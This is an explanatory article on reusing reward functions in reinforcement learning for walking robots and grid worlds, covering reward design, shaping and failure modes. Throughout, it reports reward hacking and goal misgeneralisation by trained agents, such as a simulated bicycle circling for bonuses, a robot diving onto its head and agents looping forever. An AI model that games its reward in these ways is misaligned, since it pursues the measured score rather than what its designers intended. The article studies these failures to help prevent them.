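# Reusing reward functions for new tasks in reinforcement learning, and the unintended behaviours that optimise them

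## Reward functions and what it means to reuse one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the program that controls a robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer writes a reward function, the rule that determines the agent's reward at each step. Writing a good one is slow. In a survey of 24 practitioners reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Designers therefore often start from a reward that already worked for something else. In the case study *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent working on a four-legged robot found reward terms in openly available code, ported them and tuned them instead of writing a new reward.

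### A walking robot as a decision problem

*Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) fully specifies a typical walking controller for a four-legged robot called ANYmal. The controller receives a list of 235 numbers fifty times a second, including the velocity and tilt of the body, the angle and speed of every joint, the heights of 187 points on the ground nearby, and the velocity the operator wants. This list represents the *state*, s. For each list, the controller outputs an *action*, a, which is a target angle for each of the 12 joints. The *dynamics* determine the next state from the current state and action, and they include the robot's weight and motors as well as gravity and friction. The *policy*, π, is the rule for choosing actions, here a neural network.

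The reward function for ANYmal is a weighted sum of nine terms. The main one depends on the gap between the commanded horizontal velocity c and the actual velocity v:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert c-v\rVert^2}{0.5^2}\right)$$

The velocity-tracking term equals 1 when the robot moves exactly as commanded, about 0.37 when it is off by half a metre per second, and about 0.02 when it stands still under a command to walk at 1 m/s. A second positive term rewards turning as commanded in the same way. Six penalties discourage bouncing, rocking, high torques, abrupt joint movements, jerky commands and contact with the wrong parts of the body. The last term is a small bonus for time the feet spend in the air. It is an example of *shaping*, an extra term that guides learning, in this case towards proper steps, without being a goal in itself.

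Training does not maximise the reward at any single step. It maximises the expected *return*, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$J(\pi;R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

With γ = 0.99, a common setting for this robot, a reward one second away counts for about 61% of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away for about 8%. Because the agent's objective sums these discounted rewards, a small reward that the agent can collect indefinitely may outweigh a large one that it must give up some reward to reach.

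Most of this learning happens in a simulator, a program that computes the physics of the robot and its surroundings, where falls are harmless and experience is easy to collect. Modern simulators such as *Isaac Lab* (2025) run thousands of copies of the robot at once on a graphics processor. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reports that moving physics and learning onto one such processor made training a hundred to a thousand times faster, and *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025) reports a policy trained in under 15 minutes on a laptop. The usual training method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. The policy acts in all the copies with some randomness. The algorithm then estimates whether each action led to more return than expected, and adjusts the network's parameters to make the better actions more probable. PPO also limits each update,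 so the policy improves through many small changes. *GPO* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that PPO's objective offers no further gain once the new policy has changed the probability of an action, relative to the old policy, by more than a set fraction. For ANYmal, this fraction is 20%.

### The reward design problem

A designer cares about the return only as a means. What counts in the end is a performance measure, F, such as the distance walked without a fall, and F need not be the same function as the reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made this separation the basis of a formal problem. In the notation of Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, a learning algorithm 𝒜 turns an environment E and a reward R into a policy, and the designer looks for the reward whose policy scores best:

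$$\pi_R=\mathcal{A}(E,R),\qquad R^{*}=\arg\max_{R}F(\pi_R;E)$$

The best choice of R can differ from F, as Singh and colleagues showed in a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. F rose by one for each step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to F, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, many did better than any reward based on hunger alone, and every one of these included a penalty for thirst. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04 per step, and rewards that made quenched thirst too attractive kept the agent at the water.

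The best reward also depends on the learner. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird that searched three corridors for worms, could see a worm only on reaching it, and could not remember where it had looked. With a reward of 1 per worm, which matched what the designers wanted, the bird ate fewer worms than one that moved at random (0.0000086 per step against 0.006). Adding a bonus for actions it had not taken recently raised the figure to 0.0745. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without such limits would not need this kind of correction. If so, a reward that worked well may include corrections for one particular learner's weaknesses, and these stay in the reward when somebody reuses it.

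Solving the problem takes a lot of computation. In the version that *STRIDE* (2025) applies to humanoid robots, the designer can evaluate F only by running a trained policy, so every candidate reward requires a training run. A bad score is also ambiguous, because the reward may be right and the training may have failed, as *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) points out. And F can be hard to write down. For this reason, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), on a racing game, assumes that no F is available during the search. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, replace F with a score for how well the behaviour matches a written instruction.

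### Four changes under which a reward may be reused

To reuse a reward is to keep R, or most of it, while some other part of the problem changes.

**A new target** changes F but not the robot or its surroundings. If the target is a variable in the reward, as commanded velocity is for ANYmal, a new speed requires no new formula. Other targets conflict with existing terms in the reward. For example, the penalty on vertical velocity is sensible for walking, but it would count against a robot asked to raise its body as high as possible.

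**A new body or new dynamics.** *A Concise Introduction to Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* (2022) describes one simple reward, forward speed minus a small torque penalty, that worked for a two-dimensional walker, a quadruped and a humanoid. More elaborate rewards need adjustment. Sabatini and colleagues list largely the same terms for ANYmal and the much lighter Unitree A1, but the weight on the torque penalty is twenty times larger for the A1, and the reward for their humanoids adds a penalty of 200 for falling.

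Researchers have long argued that rewards survive changes in the environment's dynamics better than policies do. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which covers methods for inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour, notes that even slight changes in the dynamics can make a learned policy unusable, whereas the reward still expresses what the expert wanted. That holds for the expert's true reward but is less safe for an inferred one, because different rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about the expert, a reward inferred under one set of dynamics is not guaranteed to produce the right behaviour under another, even when the two sets of dynamics are nearly identical.

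A reward can be reused in a new environment, where the robot is the same but the terrain, the layout or the position of objects differs. (Mathematically, these are also part of the dynamics, so separating the robot's body from its surroundings is a matter of convenience.) Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to write a reward for a version of the food-and-water grid that would work wherever the food and water were. When the two were in adjacent corners, the intended behaviour earned the most under 83% of the rewards. When they were in opposite corners, this fell to 47%, because the longer walk changed which behaviour earned the most. Writing the reward more carefully can't always solve this. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them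 all.

**A new learning algorithm.** Booth and colleagues also trained four algorithms on the same 107 reward functions and ranked the rewards by the results. For most pairs of algorithms, the two rankings were almost unrelated. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) found that a reward tuned for PPO gave a humanoid a natural walk with PPO, but abrupt arm movements with their own algorithm. Stronger penalties fixed the arm movements, but PPO trained on the revised reward then walked too slowly. Sabatini and colleagues had more success using PPO-tuned rewards unchanged with soft actor-critic, which matched or exceeded PPO's return on seven robots. On one humanoid, though, high return did not always mean natural movement, so return alone is weak evidence that a reward has carried over. A reward can fail even when the only change is to train a new policy from scratch. McKinney, Krueger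 and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found this failure in some rewards learned from human preferences. Tests on the policy trained alongside the reward may miss it.

Reusing a policy means carrying over the trained network instead of the reward function that scored it. Policy reuse has its own methods, which He and Xu survey.

### Three sources of behaviour nobody wanted

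*Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, occurs when the behaviour that earns the highest return is the wrong one. Formal definitions of it compare how two reward functions rank policies. One participant in the study by Booth and colleagues gave the agent 1.0 per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1.0 for being both. The policy that maximises the sum of these rewards is to stay at the water and drink for ever, collecting 0.3 at nearly every step and avoiding the penalties on the walk back from the food, although the values look reasonable as a ranking of situations. Better training would only make the agent drink more reliably. In the study, 83% of participants judged situations one by one in this way, and Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards.

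In other cases the reward's best behaviour is the wanted one, but training gets stuck at a *local optimum*, a behaviour that every small change makes worse. For example, a humanoid that is penalised 200 for a fall earns almost nothing for speed by standing still, but it never incurs the penalty. Its first clumsy attempts at a step may bring more falls than progress, so a method that improves by small changes can settle on standing still, although a proper walk would earn far more. The food-and-water grid may be another example. The best behaviour under one reward there was the wanted one, at least in the easier layouts. An algorithm called DDQN trained on that reward achieved 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, against 107 for another, A2C. In 30 further runs the gap narrowed to averages of roughly 139,000 and 15,000. In such cases a different learner, better exploration or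 some shaping may solve the problem without changing the definition of success in the reward.

The remaining possibility is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the policy earns high return in training by pursuing something that merely coincided with the reward there. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated it in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must dodge enemies to reach a coin. During training the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and missed the coin. The reward was correct throughout, and the agent's low score on the new levels would have revealed the failure at once. No training level separated reaching the end from getting the coin. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coin at random within the last fifth of the level during training, and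 the agent then found it wherever it was placed. Varied training levels do not always prevent the problem, however. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) still found it in grid worlds with randomly varied training levels, though less of it when training favoured the levels on which the policy fell furthest short of the best achievable return. Predicting which goal an agent will pick up from its training history remains difficult, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies that question in deliberately simple settings.

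## One walking reward used for many speeds, gaits and bodies

Rewards for walking robots usually have the same two main parts as ANYmal's, a velocity-tracking term and a set of penalties. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) describes this combination as common practice. In an early example, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues used a nine-term reward to train ANYmal in under four minutes to walk on flat ground (*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). They used the same terms for slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles.

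### The parts of the reward

The velocity-tracking term has this general form, where c is again the commanded velocity and v the actual one:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert c-v\rVert^2}{\sigma}\right)$$

The divisor σ is the *tolerance*. A larger σ means that the reward falls more slowly as the error grows.

Because of the penalties, some ways of reaching the commanded velocity earn less reward than others. In the first stage of training in *LocoWM* (2026), perfect forward tracking earns 0.75 per step, and the penalty on vertical movement is 2 times the squared vertical speed. A body that bounces at 0.5 m/s therefore loses 0.5, or two thirds of what forward tracking can earn. Smaller weights apply to rocking (0.05) and to squared joint torque (0.0002). The penalties reflect assumptions about the target. For example, the first stage also penalises tilting, but the second stage drops that penalty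 because the robot should now lean into its accelerations.

The last part is the termination rule, which ends an episode early when the robot fails. In *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025), an episode ends as soon as any part of the robot other than a foot touches the ground, partly to stop the policy from exploiting odd, non-upright ways of moving. The rule works because ending an episode forfeits all later reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that earns 1 at every step gives up a discounted total of about 100 by falling. But if the penalties outweigh the tracking reward, the total is negative, and the robot loses less by falling early. Reusing a reward with heavier penalties can therefore turn the same rule into an incentive to fall.

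### One formula for a range of speeds

ANYmal's reward is *command-conditioned*, meaning that the commanded velocity is one of its inputs. At the start of each episode the simulator draws a command at random and passes it to both the reward function and the policy. Training then maximises the return averaged over commands:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,c)\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t,c)$$

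The policy has to receive the command too. Without it, the same behaviour would earn different rewards in different episodes, and the best the policy could do would be to walk at a compromise speed. In *Learning to Walk With Less*, the forward and sideways commands each range from −1 to 1 m/s and stay fixed for the episode. After training, an operator can supply the command with a joystick, but the policy was not trained on commands outside that range.

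Designers usually keep the tolerance fixed as the command varies. Suppose σ is 0.25, the value in both *LocoWM* and the ANYmal reward. When the command is 0.5 m/s, a robot that stands still earns exp(−0.5²/0.25) = exp(−1), or about 0.37 per step, which is more than a third of the maximum, without risking a fall. When the command is 2 m/s, standing still earns exp(−16), or about 0.0000001.

At a commanded speed of 2 m/s, standing still no longer earns much reward, but starting to move adds almost none. Speeding up from rest to 0.1 m/s raises the reward by 0.16 under the slower command and by only 0.0000004 under the faster one. In *LocoWM*, one extra unit of squared torque lowers the reward by 0.0002, hundreds of times the gain at 2 m/s. An algorithm that learns through small changes is therefore more likely to reduce torque than to discover walking.

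A robot is still rewarded for idling when commands are mixed. If forward commands are spread evenly between −1 and 1 m/s, a robot that never moves collects about 44% of the maximum forward-tracking reward. But mixing can make fast walking easier to learn, because a policy can start from what it learned at slower commands. A policy that has learned to walk at 1 m/s, and does the same when the command is 2 m/s, earns a reward of 0.018. Going 0.1 m/s faster raises this to 0.039, a gain large enough to learn from. Some designers use a curriculum for this, widening the range of commands as training goes on.

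The same value of σ can give a different tolerance in a different formula. *FT-WBC* (2026), on a legged robot with an arm, also sets σ to 0.25 for velocity tracking, but its formula squares σ. The divisor is then 0.0625, so an error half as large reduces the reward as much as the full error would with a divisor of 0.25. *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) instead scales the tolerance to the target speed. Its reward is 1 between the target speed and twice that speed, and falls linearly below the target. By this formula, standing still earns 0.5 at any target.

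The tracking reward for standing still, out of a maximum of 1, is:

| Target speed | Divisor 0.25 | Divisor 0.0625 | Scaled to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.37 | 0.018 | 0.5 |
| 1 m/s | 0.018 | 0.0000001 | 0.5 |
| 2 m/s | 0.0000001 | practically 0 | 0.5 |

Scaling keeps a useful signal at high speed, but the robot is still rewarded for idling. The scaled reward was good enough for Smith and colleagues, who wanted to train a real Unitree A1 from scratch in about 20 minutes. But they first measured speed as forward velocity along the robot's own body, and the robot learned to dive onto its head, because a body pitching towards the floor moves quickly in its own forward direction. They fixed this by projecting the velocity onto the ground plane.

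When the commanded velocity is zero, the tracking term gives full reward for any behaviour that keeps the body in place, including stepping on the spot. *LocoWM* therefore penalises joint angles that differ from a default stance when the command is below 0.1. The two-legged robot's reward in *Learning Velocity-based Humanoid Locomotion* (2024) does the same.

High speeds can also require changes to the posture penalties. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) uses one reward structure for both mixed terrain and fast running on flat ground. The fast version kept the tracking formula but needed an extra term for symmetrical hips, more weight on body height to prevent sagging, and a lower reference height of 0.33 m.

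### The same reward on different bodies

A reward may need no changes between similar bodies. Sabatini and colleagues use identical weights for three four-legged Unitree robots, the A1, Go1 and Go2, and different weights for their humanoids. The humanoid reward in *Learning Velocity-based Humanoid Locomotion* keeps the velocity-tracking terms but adds others that depend on the phase of the step, including one that rewards the robot for moving on to the next phase.

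An older experiment tested how far a single reward could go without any such adjustment. Hafner, Hertweck and colleagues (2020), in *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills*, simulated seven robots built from one modular kit. One had six legs, two had four, one had three and three had two, and one of the two-legged robots also had arms. The rewards, the learning algorithm and its settings were the same for all seven. Leaving out a correction for unwanted turning, the walking reward was

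$$R = v_{\text{torso}} + 0.5\,v_{\text{feet}} + 0.1\,u$$

where the first two terms are the speeds of the torso and, on average, of the feet in the wanted direction, and u is larger when the torso is level. The formula contains no target speed and therefore no tolerance. Each robot can go as fast as its body and its training allow, but an operator cannot choose the speed.

Six of the seven robots learned to walk forwards. Those with four or six legs took 160 to 310 episodes of 20 seconds each and reached 0.59 to 0.70 m/s. The two-legged robots needed 1,100 to 1,200 episodes but reached 1.20 to 1.45 m/s, and the one with arms swung them to keep its balance. A real four-legged robot learned to walk from scratch in about 130 episodes under the same settings. It walked at roughly 0.3 m/s, half the speed of its simulated counterpart.

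The three-legged robot reached only 0.01 m/s, far below the 0.1 m/s that Hafner and colleagues treated as the minimum for walking. They do not explain this result, but the way the reward estimates speed may be a cause. The robots had no external tracking system, so the torso's speed was estimated from the movement of the lowest foot relative to the torso, on the assumption that this foot was on the ground and not slipping. Hafner and colleagues expected a three-legged robot to rely almost inevitably on friction. If its feet slid, the sliding could have been rewarded as progress.

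The reward worked better with a change that looks more drastic. Hafner and colleagues replaced the feet of two of the two-legged robots with passive skates, and the robots learned to skate, stop and turn in about as many episodes as the originals had needed to learn to walk. The designers did change the inputs to the reward, moving the points that represented each foot to the rims of the wheels and using the speed of the wheels to track them. Since the part of a rolling wheel that touches the ground does not slide, the assumption behind the speed estimate still held. Uneven ground violated the assumptions more often, and the effect depended on the body. The two-legged robots managed height differences of about 1 cm, a four-legged one 4 cm and the six-legged one up to 20 cm.

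The gait a reward produces is harder to control when a body can move in several very different ways. In *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond*, Sripada and Warrier built a 25 cm robot modelled on TARS, the block-shaped machine in the film *Interstellar*. It has four parallel legs that swing at the hip and change length. They had calculated from its mechanics that it could both walk and roll like a wheel, and the physical robot did both. They then trained a policy in simulation, extending an environment that Isaac Lab provides for humanoids and quadrupeds. The reward function rewarded moving forward and staying upright, and penalised energy use, large actions and reaching joint limits. The policy learned to walk, but not with the gait they had calculated. The outer legs did the stepping while the inner ones mostly hovered for balance.

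To make the robot roll, Sripada and Warrier added a reward for angular velocity. When the reward for heading towards the goal dominated, the robot hopped like a frog and twisted. When the angular-velocity reward dominated, it rotated a lot by rocking in place. Adjusting the reward alone never produced proper rolling. The robot rolled only after the designers also locked its outer hips at 90 degrees, so that its legs formed a wheel. It then reached about 0.51 m/s.

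Rocking in place fits the definition of reward hacking, because the dominant term rewarded it. The hop is harder to classify, because rolling may have had a higher return and the policy was stuck at a local optimum, or hopping may have had the higher return under those weights. Comparing the returns of the two gaits under the same reward would settle this, but Sripada and Warrier do not report that comparison. Locking the hips does not settle it either, because it removes many alternatives to rolling whether or not the reward favours them.

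### Gaits that a velocity reward favours

A velocity-tracking reward makes some gaits more likely even though it doesn't specify a gait. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) observed that all the learned velocity-tracking controllers they surveyed for four-legged robots trotted, moving diagonal pairs of legs together. They attributed the trotting to the requirement to keep the body at a constant velocity. The same requirement penalises a robot for slowing down after a jump or stopping in front of a hazard.

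Rudin and colleagues instead gave ANYmal a position to reach and a deadline. During the last second of a six-second episode, the robot earned a reward proportional to 1/(1 + d²), where d is its distance from the target. Before that, it received only penalties for things like torque and collisions, apart from a temporary bonus early in training for heading the right way. It could therefore take any path, at any speed and with any gait. They then compared the hardest terrain that each type of policy could cross in 95% of attempts. With velocity tracking, the widest gap was 0.15 m and the deepest pit was 0.1 m. With the deadline, these rose to 1.2 m and 0.95 m. A third policy, which earned the position reward throughout the episode, managed 0.65 m on both. The robot trained with a deadline also developed a new gait that used less energy.

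With the new target, the robot learned to wait until the last moment and then sprint, because walking incurs more penalties than standing and discounting makes later penalties count for less. Rudin and colleagues added a penalty for standing still far from the target. When the final reward period was too short, the robot also jumped or leaned towards the target just before the episode ended, which would have made a real robot crash.

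Designers who want a particular gait can also describe it in the reward. Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*, did this for Cassie, a two-legged robot. Their method divides each foot's cycle into a swing phase, when the foot should be in the air, and a stance phase, when it should be planted. With F as the force on the foot, v as its velocity and φ as the point reached in the cycle, the reward for one foot is roughly

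$$R_{\text{foot}}(\phi)=\begin{cases}-\lVert F\rVert & \text{during swing}\\ -\lVert v\rVert & \text{during stance}\end{cases}$$

The actual reward changes smoothly between phases. Shifting the two feet's cycles by half a period gives walking or running, no shift gives hopping, and intermediate shifts give galloping. Skipping requires four phases instead of two. The policy receives both the timing and the desired speed because it needs both to tell which reward applies. One policy learned to switch between hopping, galloping and walking on the real robot. The gait thus became another command, and nobody had to record an example movement for the robot to copy.

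Some changes of gait affect more than timing. In *MoE-Loco*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot to walk on either four legs or two, with an extra command value that selects the mode and switches both the reward and the termination rule. In two-legged mode, the episode ends if anything other than the rear feet and calves touches the ground after the first second. The same rule would end almost every four-legged episode at once. When one network was trained on both rewards, changes that improved one mode could make the other worse. On a mixed course in simulation, a plain network completed 57% of runs, while a network of the same size with specialised parts completed 88%.

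Velocity tracking has a similar weakness on humanoids. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Light-Loco-Parkour* that policies trained on reward alone tend to rely on their legs, and that getting them to use the arms, torso and knees takes extensive reward shaping. They kept velocity tracking for ordinary walking but used human-like example motions to teach climbing and vaulting.

Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications*, tested directly whether good velocity tracking implies the right gait. They wanted a simulated Barkour, a four-legged robot developed by Google, to walk at up to 0.7 m/s, trot at up to 1.7 m/s and, above that, bound, which means moving the front legs as one pair and the hind legs as another. They wrote these requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must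 hold over time. One condition for bounding is that all four feet are off the ground for some minimum share of the last 30 control steps. The reward depends on how far the robot is above or below the threshold for each condition, and the commanded speed determines which gait's conditions apply.

The comparison included the standard hand-written reward for the same robot, with the same learning settings and training commands. A run counted as successful if the average speed was within 15% of the command:

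| Commanded speed | Hand-written reward | Temporal-logic reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | 100% | 100% |
| 1.9 m/s | 100%, without bounding | 100% |
| 2.0 m/s | 0% | 100% |
| 2.1 m/s | 0% | 70% |

At 1.9 m/s, the success rate alone could not distinguish the two policies, although only one used the intended gait. The policy trained on the temporal-logic reward also worked at speeds slightly above 1.9 m/s, the highest commanded in training. At 0.3 m/s, however, it used about twice as much energy per metre as the policy trained on the hand-written reward.

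Atasever and colleagues judged the gaits by watching videos. They set the thresholds in the conditions from 50 recorded runs per gait by separately trained expert policies, so writing this reward required already having a reasonable version of each gait. The robot almost always succeeded in switching between walking and trotting during a run, but switching between trotting and bounding was unreliable. When the reward covered the previous 10 steps, the robot switched from trotting to bounding in 50% to 90% of attempts but returned to trotting in at most 10%. A window of 20 steps largely reversed this pattern.

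### The same reward with another learner

Atasever and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.955, so a reward one second away counted for about 10% as much as an immediate one. With the more common factor of 0.99, it would have counted for 61%. Someone who reuses a reward can easily change a setting like this without thinking of it as part of the task.

Booth and colleagues measured how much such settings matter in the food-and-water grid, known as Hungry Thirsty. Each episode lasts 200 steps, and a reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They chose each number from nine values and excluded reward functions that obviously favour drinking for ever, which left 5,196. They trained a simple learner, Q-learning, ten times on each, and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates.

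They then compared the rankings of the rewards, as they had for different algorithms, using a correlation where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation was between 0.04 and 0.12 when they changed the discount factor, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate. How well a reward worked with one setting therefore barely predicted how well it would work with another.

One of these rewards gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 2,000 training episodes, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 spent an average of roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps without hunger. With 0.99, the range was only 5,000 to 20,000. This may be partly because Q-learning has to adjust its estimates much further with the higher discount factor. An agent that always receives −1 has a discounted return of −5 with 0.8 and −100 with 0.99.

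Correlations between different algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. PPO and A2C had the highest correlation, and they were the only pair with the same best reward, which was the performance measure itself.

The study of 30 practitioners showed how people arrive at rewards that suit one learner. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for finishing in the top ten. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain performance measure, yet 97% of participants added shaping. Potential-based shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but improvised shaping may not.

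Booth and colleagues found that 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68%) had overfitted their reward, meaning they had passed over one that worked better with some other learner. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN, then submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. The 68% figure depends on a fairly strict test, though. Participants counted as having overfitted if any earlier reward beat their final one by 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps in every 200, with any of three standard algorithms. The test also ignored the algorithm each participant had chosen, so the final reward may still have been the best one for that algorithm.

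All of these results come from one small grid. Sabatini and colleagues successfully moved PPO-tuned rewards to another algorithm on seven robots, which suggests that the problem is not equally severe everywhere. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward. The first defines the task and stays fixed to measure success. The second is one of the learner's settings, and practitioners should expect to retune it whenever the learner changes.

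## The bicycle that rode in circles and the bonuses that are safe to add

Improvised shaping, which Booth and colleagues saw in nearly all their participants' rewards, can lead an agent away from its task. A well-known example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 m away.

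*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), an article in Danish, describes the set-up of the balancing task. The agent received the lean of the bicycle, how fast the lean was changing, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how to shift its weight. Its only reward was a penalty for falling over. The longest of its first 151 rides was 7 m, and on average agents fell about 500 times before they could balance for 1,000 seconds.

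A penalty for falling gives an agent no reason to ride in any particular direction, so the second task needed another reward. Randløv and Alstrøm first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around its starting point.

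Suppose the bonus was one point for every metre closer to the goal. On a circle with a radius of 20 m, the bicycle gets about 40 m closer during half of each lap and loses those 40 m during the other half, so it earns about 40 points per lap. After 25 laps it has earned about 1,000 points, as much as riding all the way to the goal would have earned, and it can keep going. Subtracting one point for every metre lost would have reduced the total for each lap to zero.

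Circling may still not have been the best behaviour under this reward. It earns only about a third as much per metre as riding straight, so it earns more overall only if distant rewards are discounted lightly enough. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a straight ride of 500 steps, rewards after the arrival would count for less than 1% of their value, and riding straight would earn more. Circling would then be a local optimum, which an agent that had only just learned to balance could easily settle into. Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that their reward function rewarded circling, which is true whether or not circling was the best behaviour.

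### Potential-based shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a kind of bonus that cannot change which behaviour is best. The designer first chooses a function Φ that assigns a number, the *potential*, to every state. For example, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. For a step from state s to state s′, the bonus is

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

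where γ is the discount factor used in the return. The designer adds F to the original reward R. The theorem states that the best policies under R + F are exactly the best policies under R, for any potential, any original reward and any dynamics.

The proof adds up the bonuses over one episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. With discounting, the first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. The positive part of each step cancels the negative part of the next, which leaves

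$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In an episode that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Either way,

$$J(\pi;R+F)=J(\pi;R)-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$$

The agent has no influence over its starting state, so the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that the cancellation happens on every path, so the result also covers agents that observe only part of the state, as robots usually do. The result also means that R and R + F explain the same best behaviour equally well, which is one reason rewards inferred from behaviour are ambiguous.

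Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other bonus based on state transitions can change the best policy for some dynamics and some original reward. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the undiscounted case, where a safe bonus must add up to zero around every loop. If some loop has a positive total, there is a task in which going round it for ever earns more than finishing. If the total is negative, the bonus could spoil the task of patrolling that loop. If every loop adds up to zero, the bonus collected between two states is the same by every route, so it must be a difference in potential. A bonus of another form may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to check that it is.

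### A loop with numbers

Klassen illustrates the problem with four squares in a row that lead to a goal. Each step between squares, in either direction, has a reward of −1, and the step from the last square into the goal has a reward of 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each step to the right between squares. A step right then has a reward of 2 and a step left still has a reward of −1, so the agent gains 1 on every round trip. Without discounting, the agent gets more reward by going back and forth for ever than by reaching the goal.

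If the four squares have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and γ = 1, a step right still earns a bonus of 3, but a step left has a bonus of −3. The bonuses cancel over a round trip, so its total reward is −2, as it was originally.

With γ = 0.99, the bonuses no longer cancel exactly within one lap. From the second square, a step right earns 0.99 × 6 − 3 = 2.94, and the step back earns 0.99 × 3 − 6 = −3.03. Discounted to the start of the lap, the total is about −0.06. This does not make looping worse than finishing, because an agent that finishes also loses potential. The goal has a potential of 0, so the last step has a bonus of −9. Counting only the bonuses, the discounted totals from the second square are:

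| Behaviour | Plain bonus of 3 | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 5.97 | −3 |
| One round trip, then the goal | 8.85 | −3 |
| Back and forth for ever | 150.75 | −3 |

The plain bonus favours looping, but whether it changes the best behaviour depends on the other rewards. With a bonus of 3, looping for ever earns about 51 in total and going straight to the goal earns 102, so going to the goal is still best. A bonus of 5 would make looping best, because it would then earn 151 and going to the goal would earn 106. Someone reusing the plain bonus would have to repeat this calculation for each new task.

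Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried a bonus like the bicycle's on PPO agents in a 9 × 9 grid. The agent had to reach the opposite corner through the only gap in a line of wall or lava. It earned a bonus for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal and lost nothing for increasing it. None of the 20 agents learned either task, and in testing they looped in nearly every episode. A loop of stepping forward, turning round, stepping back and turning round again takes six actions. Repeating it forever can be worth about 2.0 in discounted bonuses, whereas reaching the goal is worth less than 1. When the bonus used the same distances in the potential-based form, all ten agents learned the wall task and seven of ten learned the lava task.

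### An old potential in a new task

Suppose a designer used the negative distance to a goal as the potential, and the goal then moves. Because the theorem holds for any potential, the old potential cannot make the old location the best place to go, although a reward given at every step for being near that location could.

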